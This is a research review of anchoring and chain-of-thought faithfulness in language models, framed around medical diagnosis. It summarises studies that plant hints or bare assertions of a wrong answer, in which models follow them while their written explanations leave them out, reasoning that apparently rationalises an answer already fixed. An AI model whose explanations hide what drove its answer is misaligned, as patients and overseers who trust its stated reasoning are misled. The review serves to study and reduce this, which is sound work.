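Researchers have seen models reason backwards in this way outside medicine. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe or intend. The models often started from the answer options and tried to justify one of them. They chose tempting wrong options less often when they had to reason first and match their conclusion to an option afterwards.

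*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives examples from a system that can run searches. In one, thinking brought up a strongly held belief about part of the question, and the model wrote a search query that would confirm it. With thinking turned off, the model wrote a neutral query and found the answer in one search. In another, which the paper labels premature closure, the model reasoned that it could not reach an online document and gave up without searching. These cases were chosen to illustrate how thinking can hurt, so they don't show how often it does.

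### What models leave out of their explanations

The classic demonstration is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They gave models a few worked examples before the real question and arranged the examples to favour a particular answer. According to the summary by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model's answer followed the bias, but its written reasoning gave a different explanation and did not mention the biased examples. Because Turpin and colleagues had planted the real cause of the answer, they could tell that the reasoning omitted it.

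In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) studied whether reasoning models disclose the hints that influence their answers. The disclosure rate is often below 20%, according to a summary by Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. Reasoning models may still be an improvement over ordinary models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, substantially more faithful, though the study used only one type of hint and one set of general-knowledge questions.

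Medical questions give similar results. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", to 100 MedQA questions. ChatGPT-5 chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but still usually followed it.

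A model could take a flat statement that B is correct as information from whoever set the question, so following it is not clearly anchoring. An explanation that omits the statement is unfaithful either way. Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler bias, making B the right answer to every worked example. This had almost no effect, and the models wrongly chose B only 1 or 2% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust than the ones Turpin and colleagues tested, or that MedQA may be too easy to reveal the bias.

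Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading sentence on the same 8,627 medical questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the wrong option was correct. They tested GPT-5.4 and two models that show their full reasoning traces, the small R1-14B and the larger gpt-oss-120b. On a subset of 1,153 questions, they had a language model check whether the trace and the final response mentioned the misleading sentence.

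| Model | Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response silent about the claim | Response silent about the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

So the bare assertion had more influence, and the responses mentioned it less often. The reasoning traces mentioned the misleading sentence much more often, in 81 to 98% of cases. Some of the difference from Chen and colleagues' much lower figure may come from the definition, because Linzmayer and Elhadad count any mention, even in a trace that goes on to reject the suggestion. A trace can also mention an anchor without identifying it as the reason for the answer.

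The effect depended heavily on who made the suggestion. The bare assertion raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points when the prompt attributed it to an authority, 53 points when it had no particular source and 4 points when it came from the patient. The small effect of the patient's suggestion is encouraging for the man with chest pain, but he is talking to the model himself, and these were examination questions with one added sentence.

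### Whether the reasoning affects the answer at all

Failing to mention an anchor is one kind of unfaithfulness. A more basic possibility is that the model would give the same answer whatever it wrote. Lanham and colleagues devised four tests that change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer:

1. Cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for an answer at that point. If the answer is already the same after one sentence, the later ones probably did not determine it.
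2. Insert a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. If the answer doesn't change, the model may be ignoring what it wrote.
3. Replace the reasoning with rows of dots. If accuracy still improves, the benefit comes from the extra computation and not from the words.
4. Reword the reasoning. If accuracy drops, the exact phrasing may have carried information that a reader can't see.

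In the second test, the reasoning clearly affected the answer to one of their questions. The question was what share of a population has at least four televisions if 30% own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two numbers and got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

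They ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 samples of reasoning per question. The table below gives the results for five of the sets. Its last two columns show roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
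|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model relied on its reasoning for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. The dots did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks, and rewording the reasoning made little difference, so where reasoning helps, its content seems to matter. Larger models relied on reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. A model that can answer correctly without reasoning does not need it, which suggests that reasoning will influence a strong model mainly on cases that are hard for it.

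These tests can't establish faithfulness by themselves because, as Lanham and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning written after the answer is fixed may still be faithful. A physician who recognises shingles at a glance can give the true reasons for her diagnosis afterwards. The researchers also had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers. Their questions contained no anchor, so the tests show whether reasoning affects an answer but not whether it helps the model resist a suggestion.

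Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, adapted the approach to medicine, testing 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed clinical details, such as the patient's age or the severity of the illness, and checked whether the reasoning reflected the change. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug.

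Among the 11 models with readable reasoning, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the change in 72.9% of cases. Physicians who reviewed a sample thought the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the edits, so keeping it was not in itself a mistake. The problem is that the new detail was missing from the reasoning. However, a model could have noticed the detail and correctly judged it irrelevant without writing so, and the 72.9% figure would count that as a failure.

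Two other tests support the same conclusion. Deleting, altering or cutting short the reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy in the median model. In the nine models tested with both prompts, step-by-step prompting did no better than asking for the answer directly, with a median difference of −0.4 points. Most of these models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though the first test also included GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. In that test, the models could still see the full question, so they may have solved it again without relying on the damaged reasoning.

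Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the finding that each step of its reasoning relied on, then blacked out that finding in the question and ran the model again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. But examination cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may not change the answer even if the model uses them all. The deletions also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but for ChatGPT-5 this is weak evidence against the written reasoning, because the model had only eight wrong answers to correct.

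Advocates hope that reasoning loosens an anchor, and the critics' mechanism requires that it sometimes strengthens one. Neither can happen if reasoning has no effect on the answer. The best evidence for the critics' mechanism comes from a further experiment by Linzmayer and Elhadad. They took 40 traces in which R1-14B had chosen the suggested wrong answer without mentioning the suggestion. They cut each trace at intervals of four sentences, attached the part before the cut to a copy of the question without the suggestion, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining pull towards the wrong answer therefore had to come from the reasoning.

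After a fabricated claim, the typical trace reached a 50% chance of producing the wrong answer about 35% of the way through. After a bare assertion, it reached that chance 72% of the way through. A false clinical claim apparently gives the model something to build an argument on from the start, whereas a bare assertion affects the reasoning mostly near its conclusion. The later rise may also be normal, since models often commit to an answer late, and the experiment had no clean traces for comparison.

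This is close to a direct demonstration of rationalisation, because the reasoning did not mention the anchor but still passed on its influence. It does not show how common the problem is, because the researchers used one small model and selected silent traces from cases in which the suggestion had clearly changed the answer. That selection may also explain the contrast with Xu and colleagues, who mostly gave models ordinary questions without a suggested answer.

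### Reflection after a first answer

A model that starts with a biased argument could still correct itself. Reasoning models often write "wait" and check their work, which looks like the reflection that helped Mamede's residents. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what this checking achieves. They collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used a language model to mark every point where a possible answer appeared. They counted everything after the first one as reflection.

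More than 90% of the reflections kept the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure overstates the problem, because many first answers were right and a good check should confirm those. A fairer measure is the share of wrong answers that get corrected. If a model first answers 70 of 100 problems correctly and reflection raises that to 73 (invented but realistic numbers), it has corrected a net three of the 30 errors, or one in ten, which is still few for so much text. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports an even weaker result for DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after a completed answer corrected only five failures, all in formatting.

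Reflection may help more during training. Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on solutions that contained either one or six candidate answers. The model trained on six scored about 4 points higher, but almost all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. If diagnosis works the same way, it is better to ask for alternatives before the model names a preferred diagnosis. The differential prompt for the man with chest pain does this, but he has already named one in his message. His case is also harder than algebra, because a model can check a calculation by redoing it but cannot check for a heart attack without an ECG.

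### When written steps lower accuracy

Written reasoning can also make answers worse when nobody has suggested an answer to the model. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared two prompts on 95 models and 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from patient records, case reports and online consultations. One prompt asked only for the final answer, and the other asked the model to solve the task step by step first.

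Of the 95 models, 82 (86.3%) did worse with the step-by-step prompt. GPT-4o's average score fell from 44.2 to 40.7, DeepSeek-R1's from 44.2 to 42.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 44.8 to 43.3. Weaker models tended to lose more. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points. In the four models the researchers examined more closely, the relative loss grew as the reasoning got longer. They compared the two prompts on the same items, so item difficulty alone does not explain this pattern.

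The loss may not carry over fully to diagnosis, because many of the tasks involve extracting or coding information from a record, which depends more on careful reading than on weighing alternatives. Because DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, its result is not a comparison of reasoning with no reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3 to check four models' reasoning for faults on three hospital-record tasks, two of them diagnostic. It found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's traces and in 23 to 28% of those from the other three models. It found omissions of important facts in only 1.7 to 3.0% of traces from the three general-purpose models, but in 88% of those from Me-LLaMA, a medical model. A clinician also noticed that models sometimes treated a patient's past condition as current, which is how an old diagnosis can anchor a new one.

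By these figures, invented findings are a bigger problem for most models than selective use of true ones. But the clinician's review showed only that nearly all the omissions o3 flagged were real. It didn't measure how many o3 missed, and omissions are harder for a judge to spot than invented findings, which appear in the text.

Psychology offers one guide to when reasoning will hurt. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, chose six tasks on which people do worse if they put their thoughts into words. They expected models to suffer too, but only where people and models share the same limitation. Reasoning did harm models on three of the tasks:

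- Learning an artificial grammar. The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new one followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% with step-by-step reasoning. Seven of the eight other comparisons also showed a fall, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception.
- Recognising a face among five similar ones. All six models did worse, with GPT-4o falling from 64.0% to 51.2%.
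- Learning labels for ten vehicles when the obvious rule had exceptions. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list without reasoning and 12.5 with it.

The vehicle task is the closest to anchoring. One feature matched the right label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's unique colour identified it perfectly. After the first pass, the model could look up every vehicle's correct label in its context. Without reasoning, GPT-4o did this by the second or third pass. With reasoning, its score stayed at about eight out of ten, which is what it would get by following the 80% rule. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning led it to rely on the general rule instead of the labels in its context. A model that reasons "burning pain after a meal is usually reflux" and neglects the man's age and smoking would make a similar mistake.

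On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently lower accuracy. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 73% to 68%. It made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. When models had to choose the best of four apartments from long lists of good and bad features, reasoning usually helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 81% to 95% when one apartment was clearly the best, although Llama 3.1 70B did much worse because it often failed to give an answer. Liu and colleagues' 2025 conference version describes the effects on these three tasks as mixed.

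Diagnosis has something in common with both groups. Recognising a typical rash resembles recognising a face, while comparing reflux with a heart attack across a list of written findings resembles choosing an apartment. The apartment result supports the advocates in cases like the man's, provided the model's comparison includes all the findings. Among newer models, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B still did worse with thinking turned on in some tests of handling letters and words, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well either way.

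### Scoring each diagnosis against the case

If a model's own argument may be biased, an obvious remedy is to measure from outside how well the case supports each diagnosis. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tried this with a second language model. They gave it the description of a case, followed by "The final diagnosis is", and calculated how predictable each candidate diagnosis was as the next words. For a diagnosis of N tokens, the score is

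perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(each token | case, earlier tokens of the diagnosis))

A lower score means the diagnosis is more predictable. If a diagnosis has two tokens with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, their geometric mean is 0.2 and the perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5.

They scored lists of ten diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA2 had produced for 392 published case reports. The median score was 43.3 for correct diagnoses and 133.3 for incorrect ones, but the two groups overlapped widely. Given one correct and one incorrect diagnosis at random, the score would identify the correct one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Within a single list, the correct diagnosis scored better than the average incorrect one in 88 to 91% of the lists that contained it. It did not reliably score better than the best-scoring incorrect one, which is the comparison that matters when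 a patient has suggested a tempting wrong answer.

Hirosawa and colleagues point out that the method can give a diagnosis a high score because its name is common or because its words already appear in the case. This weakness matters especially for anchoring. If a patient writes "It's my reflux again", the word "reflux" becomes very predictable whatever is causing the pain. The researchers removed the physicians' assessments from the case reports before scoring. Anyone using the method on a patient's message would need to remove the patient's opinion too. That might also remove real evidence, since a history of reflux makes reflux more likely.

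### Incomplete reasoning can still improve an answer

The advocates have a good reply to much of this evidence, which is that reasoning can improve an answer even when it leaves out something that influenced it. Suppose patients suggest a wrong diagnosis in 100 cases, and a model gets 60 right when it answers directly and 70 right when it reasons first. If its reasoning never mentions the patients' suggestions, the model scores zero on a test of disclosure, even though reasoning prevented ten errors. The suggestions may still explain many of the 30 remaining errors.

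Xu and colleagues call reasoning decorative when it does not cause the answer, and unfaithful only when it also misdescribes what did. Decorative reasoning can still help a reader check the answer. On Lanham's algebra problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and rows of dots did not, which shows that reasoning is not always decorative. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) likewise finds that thinking models often recover from their own errors on tasks that need extended reasoning, though they gain little or do worse on tasks that mainly require recognising a pattern.

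To settle the matter for anchoring, researchers need to give the same model the same anchor with and without reasoning and compare the answers. Studies of other biases have made this kind of comparison, with conflicting results. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning reduced implicit social bias by up to 91% in some settings. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) turned thinking on and off in four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how much a source influenced them when its methods merely looked plausible. Thinking made this effect slightly larger in two models, much larger in Qwen3 32B (from 0.11 to 0.24 on the paper's index) and slightly smaller in Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper concludes that reasoning neither creates nor corrects the weakness.

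For a patient, the answer matters more than a full account of its causes. If a man says he thinks he has reflux, a model might write "since you think it's your reflux, take an antacid and rest", which accurately reports the reason for its advice, but the advice is dangerous. Another model might give reflux too much weight because of his opinion and never mention that opinion, yet still write that his age and smoking make a heart attack possible and that he needs an ECG now.

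## The view that resistance must be trained or built into the system

Advocates and critics of these prompts disagree about how written reasoning affects anchoring, but both start with a model that is already biased towards the anchor. Other researchers think the prompt is the wrong place to fix this bias. They want to train the model so that anchors influence it less, or to put it inside a larger system that checks its first answer.

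### Why a prompt may not be enough

An instruction to reason carefully does nothing until a model carries it out, and that model is the one with the bias, reading the same message with the same anchor in it. If d stands for the instruction, the reasoning comes from

P(reasoning | case, anchor, d)

Adding d can greatly change the reasoning, but the anchor remains, and the model itself has to determine how much to discount it.

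In the invented case, men with reflux would say "It's my reflux again" twice as often as men whose pain has another cause, but the anchored model had treated it as 12 times as often. If the model now answers "ten times" when asked for this ratio, the odds are 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 and the probability is 88%. It has followed the instruction and shown its working, but its estimate has hardly changed from 90%. The mechanics who valued the Opel had an advantage over the model, because the request for counterarguments came with a friend's contrary opinion.

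This argument isn't enough on its own, since it applies to every instruction and models follow many instructions well. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a prompt helps by giving GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B questions designed to trigger 30 biases of judgement, including anchoring. Adding an instruction to think carefully, rely on objective facts and evaluate all options fairly made the models slightly worse. The share of answers that matched those given without the biasing detail fell by 4.4 percentage points.

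The effect varied widely around the average. The instruction improved the score for the illusion of control by 7.7 points but lowered the score for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards, by 21 points. Anchoring was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most, so its score changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points. The instruction resembles the appeal to be fair and unbiased that did little to help people in Lord's experiments. It did not require the models to name an alternative, so the result is stronger evidence against general warnings than against differential-diagnosis prompts.

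### Where the bias comes from

A developer who wants to train a bias away needs to know which stage of training produced it. Models first learn to predict text in pretraining, and developers then finetune them on a much smaller set of instructions and responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of the two stages by swapping the finetuning data between models.

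The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both Tulu-2, the instruction set normally used with OLMo, and Flan, the one normally used with T5. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, because chance affects how a model turns out, and scored every model on 32 cognitive biases. Models with the same instruction data should have similar scores if finetuning creates the biases, while models with the same pretrained base should have similar scores if pretraining does.

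Models with the same base had more similar scores than models tuned on the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. It was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in six models that other teams had built on Llama 2 and Mistral. Even 0.104 is low, though, so models with the same base still differed a good deal.

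Their results for anchoring fit the general pattern. In this test, the model plays a manager who must decide what percentage of a resource to allocate. The anchored version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to allocate more than, say, 74%. A positive score means the answer moved towards the anchor. The table gives the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

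| Base model | Finetuned on Tulu-2 | Finetuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.14) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| T5-11B | 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.29) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.19) |

Changing the base model shifts the average anchoring score by about 0.1, compared with less than 0.01 for changing the instruction data. But the three T5 models finetuned on Tulu-2 differ by up to 0.3, so this result is only suggestive. The amount of finetuning may matter too. The publicly released Flan-T5 scored 0.33, about twice the score of the versions that Itzhak and colleagues finetuned on a small sample of the same data with a method that takes less compute. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot show that the pretraining text is responsible.

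Itzhak and colleagues conclude that developers may do better to intervene during pretraining, for example by removing harmful training examples or tracking bias scores as training proceeds. A hospital that buys a finished model could not do this. However, the experiment used Tulu-2 and Flan, which are general-purpose instruction sets not designed to reduce anchoring. It shows that ordinary finetuning leaves most biases in place, but targeted finetuning might still remove them.

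### Training a model to give the same reasoning with and without the anchor

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tried targeted finetuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their method works as follows:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question with no suggested answer, ask it to reason step by step, and save what it writes.
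2. Make a second version of the question in which the user suggests that one of the options, chosen at random, is correct.
3. Finetune the model to respond to the second version with the reasoning it wrote for the first.
4. Test the model on new kinds of questions and on biases that were not part of the training.

The training doesn't require known correct answers, because the target is the model's own unbiased reasoning. The random choice in the second step makes the suggestion correct some of the time, so the model does not simply learn to reject whatever the user proposes.

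The training set had 10,000 such pairs, half with written reasoning and half with direct answers, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. As a control, Chua and colleagues gave another copy of the model a similar amount of extra training without any suggested answers. They measured how much more often each model chose a particular wrong option when the prompt favoured it than when it did not. Two biases needed a different measure, which was how often the model changed its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" or after the options changed places. The results, in percentage points, include:

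| Source of bias | Original model | Control training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a right answer | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Model's side of the chat already contains a wrong answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
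| Two options change places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight biases not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

Consistency training reduced the bias it targeted by 86% and eight other biases, which it did not train on, by an average of 37%. The control model is a fairer baseline, because any extra training helped a little. Compared with that model, the average for the eight untrained biases was 29% lower (27 versus 38).

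The training helped less than average in two situations that matter for a medical model. One is when the prompt contains an argument for a wrong answer, as it might when a patient says "it came on right after lunch, so it must be reflux". The model still followed wrong arguments far more often than chance, and Chua and colleagues suspect that it copies the faulty steps from the prompt. The improvement was also modest when the model had already given a wrong answer earlier in the conversation, such as "This sounds like reflux".

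The method also reduced coherent biased reasoning, the kind of rationalisation that is hardest for a reader to detect. Chua and colleagues checked responses to one set of questions by hand and found that the share with biased reasoning that was internally consistent and supported the wrong answer fell from 27.2% to 15.1% after training. Training on direct answers alone reduced bias in written reasoning by 30%, which suggests that biased answers and biased arguments have a common cause, as critics of chain-of-thought prompting maintain.

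The side effects were small. Accuracy on questions without a bias was 61.5%, compared with 62.9% for the original model and 61.1% for the control. But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake exactly, so the model had learned to ignore some input that it should have used.

That last result points to a deeper problem for diagnosis. A model is right to ignore a randomly chosen suggestion because it contains no information, but a patient's opinion often does contain some. In the invented case, reflux has a probability of 43% without the man's remark and 60% with it. A perfectly consistent model would answer 43% both times, so training would take it from giving the remark too much weight to giving it none. Developers could instead train on suggestions that are right as often as real patients are, but they would then need to know the correct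 diagnoses, and not needing them is the method's main advantage.

Consistency training also does not directly address premature closure. The model learns to reproduce the reasoning it would have written without the anchor, so if that reasoning recommends an antacid before anyone has done an ECG, the training will preserve the mistake.

### Changing the model's internal activity

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce bias without retraining the model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these for prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut and for matching prompts that discouraged it, and took the average difference as the direction of the bias. While the model was answering, they subtracted a multiple of that direction:

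h′ = h − αv

Here h is the activations at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength of the change. With the best settings, the change reduced the bias score for judgement biases by about 28%, averaged over Llama and Qwen.

The method probably had not found anything specific to bias. In a test at moderate strength, the direction for judgement biases lowered Llama's bias score by 0.121, and random directions lowered it by 0.111. In Qwen, the reductions were 0.120 and 0.123. Disturbing either model in almost any way seems to have lowered its bias score.

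Steering Qwen against judgement biases also reduced its average score on 25 other tests by 19 points, and one of the stronger settings lowered its MedQA score by 50.5 points. A model that has lost much of its medical knowledge would not help the man, even if it resisted his opinion about his reflux. Llama kept its abilities, but only because the researchers tested them at a much lower steering strength (0.1 instead of 2.6), where its score for judgement biases fell by just 0.06.

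### Reasoning models still anchor

Reasoning models seem less susceptible to numerical anchors, but their training may not remove the need for more specialised measures. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, the small R1-14B still followed most of the bare assertions.

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, tested the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 on 100 MedQA questions, and it answered 93 correctly. A clinician reviewed the reasoning behind the seven errors. The researchers classified two as misapplied treatment protocols and one each as anchoring, confusing a cause with its consequence, overinterpreting a laboratory value, confusing two forms of an enzyme, and overinvestigating.

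The anchoring error occurred in the case of a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. The model focused on duodenal atresia, a complete blockage of the first part of the bowel that is present from birth. A complete blockage would have caused symptoms well before three weeks, and the scans during pregnancy had been normal. The correct diagnosis was annular pancreas, a ring of pancreatic tissue around the bowel. No one had suggested atresia to the model, so the anchor came from its own initial match to a textbook pattern.

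Anchoring may be the wrong name for this error, however. Moëll and colleagues point out that the reasoning trace eventually reached the correct option, yet the model then gave the letter for atresia. If so, the model had moved past its first impression while reasoning, but its final answer did not follow from that reasoning. A developer would fix that fault differently, by making the answer depend more closely on the reasoning.

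The model's reasoning averaged 8,118 characters for the wrong answers and 3,648 for the right ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest that the extra length may reflect uncertainty or an attempt to rationalise a wrong conclusion. Harder questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more errors, and seven errors are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The study shows that a strong reasoning model can fixate on a diagnosis even when no patient has suggested one. It does not show how often the model would follow a patient's wrong suggestion, because the questions contained none. It is also not evidence against consistency training, because DeepSeek trained R1 to reason well in general, whereas Chua and colleagues trained their model specifically to reason the same way whether or not the user had suggested an answer.

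### A second opinion inside the system

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still change the system around it. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations*, built a simulated medical team from four copies of GPT-4 Turbo, each with its own instructions:

- A junior doctor makes the initial diagnosis and, after the discussion, gives a final one and an alternative.
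- Another junior doctor acts as devil's advocate, pointing out inconsistencies and proposing other diagnoses.
- A senior doctor identifies cognitive biases and tries to prevent premature closure.
- A recorder summarises the discussion.

The team of agents was tested on 16 cases in which real physicians had made a wrong diagnosis because of a cognitive bias. The agents saw only what the physicians had known before their initial diagnosis. In one case, a young woman had sharp chest pain, and the original report on her chest X-ray described nothing acute. The first agent diagnosed a clot in the lung. After discussion, the team put the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, first in three of five runs, even though the X-ray report had missed it.

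Over five runs of each case, the initial diagnosis was wrong in all 80 attempts. After the discussion, the leading diagnosis was right in 57 attempts (71%), and one of the final two diagnoses was right in 64 (80%). The team failed on three cases in all five runs.

The improvement looks enormous partly because the initial accuracy was low. Ke and colleagues chose cases that had misled physicians and told the first agent to make swift assumptions. They did not test GPT-4 Turbo without that instruction, so it may have got some of the cases right unaided. The final answers also benefited from extra computation, a senior doctor agent and a chance to reconsider, as well as from the devil's advocate's challenge. The study did not separate these effects, because it neither gave a single agent a second attempt nor ran the team without the devil's advocate. Mamede's residents also improved when they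 went back over a case, without anyone arguing against them.

Every initial diagnosis was wrong, so the challenger could not talk the team out of a correct one. Mussweiler and Strack warn that considering the opposite can spoil an accurate judgement, and that warning applies here too. To learn whether a devil's advocate helps overall, researchers would need to include cases in which the first impression is right and count how often the team abandons it.

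### A panel that can order tests

Ke's panel could only discuss the information it already had. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) let a similar panel gather more. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. The diagnosing system starts with a short summary of the case, and at each turn it can ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. If the system orders a test missing from the published case, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result.

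This design measures closure more directly than an examination question does, because the system has to decide when it has enough information. Caution also costs money, because each visit is charged at $300 and each test at its estimated price at a US health system.

In Microsoft's panel, one model plays five roles. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring and contradictory evidence, and proposes tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little, and Dr. Checklist checks that the panel's work is consistent and its test names are valid. The panel then agrees on the next action.

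A published transcript shows how the roles worked in the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel ranked IgG4-related disease, an inflammatory condition, first and Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood-cell disorder, second. Dr. Challenger noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester but accepted that a blood test for IgG4 was quicker and cheaper. This challenge kept Erdheim-Chester under consideration, but the panel moved it to first place only after the IgG4 result came back normal. The panel then ordered a biopsy and leg X-rays.

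With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, the results were:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a basic prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel without a budget cut the cost by 40%, so its results did not come from ordering more tests. Its 3.3-point gain in accuracy over o3 alone was not statistically significant, but the gain from combining several panels was. Most other models improved significantly with a single panel, and weaker ones improved most. These costs cover only medical care. Running the model added about 15 cents a case, which is much less than the cost of a needless scan.

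Nori and colleagues read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and report that o3 often seemed to anchor on its initial impression, while the panel looked for evidence against its own and changed course. In their main example, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 fixated on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795. But Dr. Hypothesis, not the challenger, raised the possibility of a poison taken in hospital, so even this example does not show what the challenger contributed.

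No experiment in the study isolates Dr. Challenger's contribution. The basic prompt told o3 to ask questions and order tests but did not ask for a differential, whereas the panel had a ranked list, a method for choosing tests, a check on costs and an internal debate. A better comparison would keep the panel and the amount of computation the same but give Dr. Challenger a neutral task, such as summarising the findings. If accuracy then fell, the difference would be due to the challenge itself.

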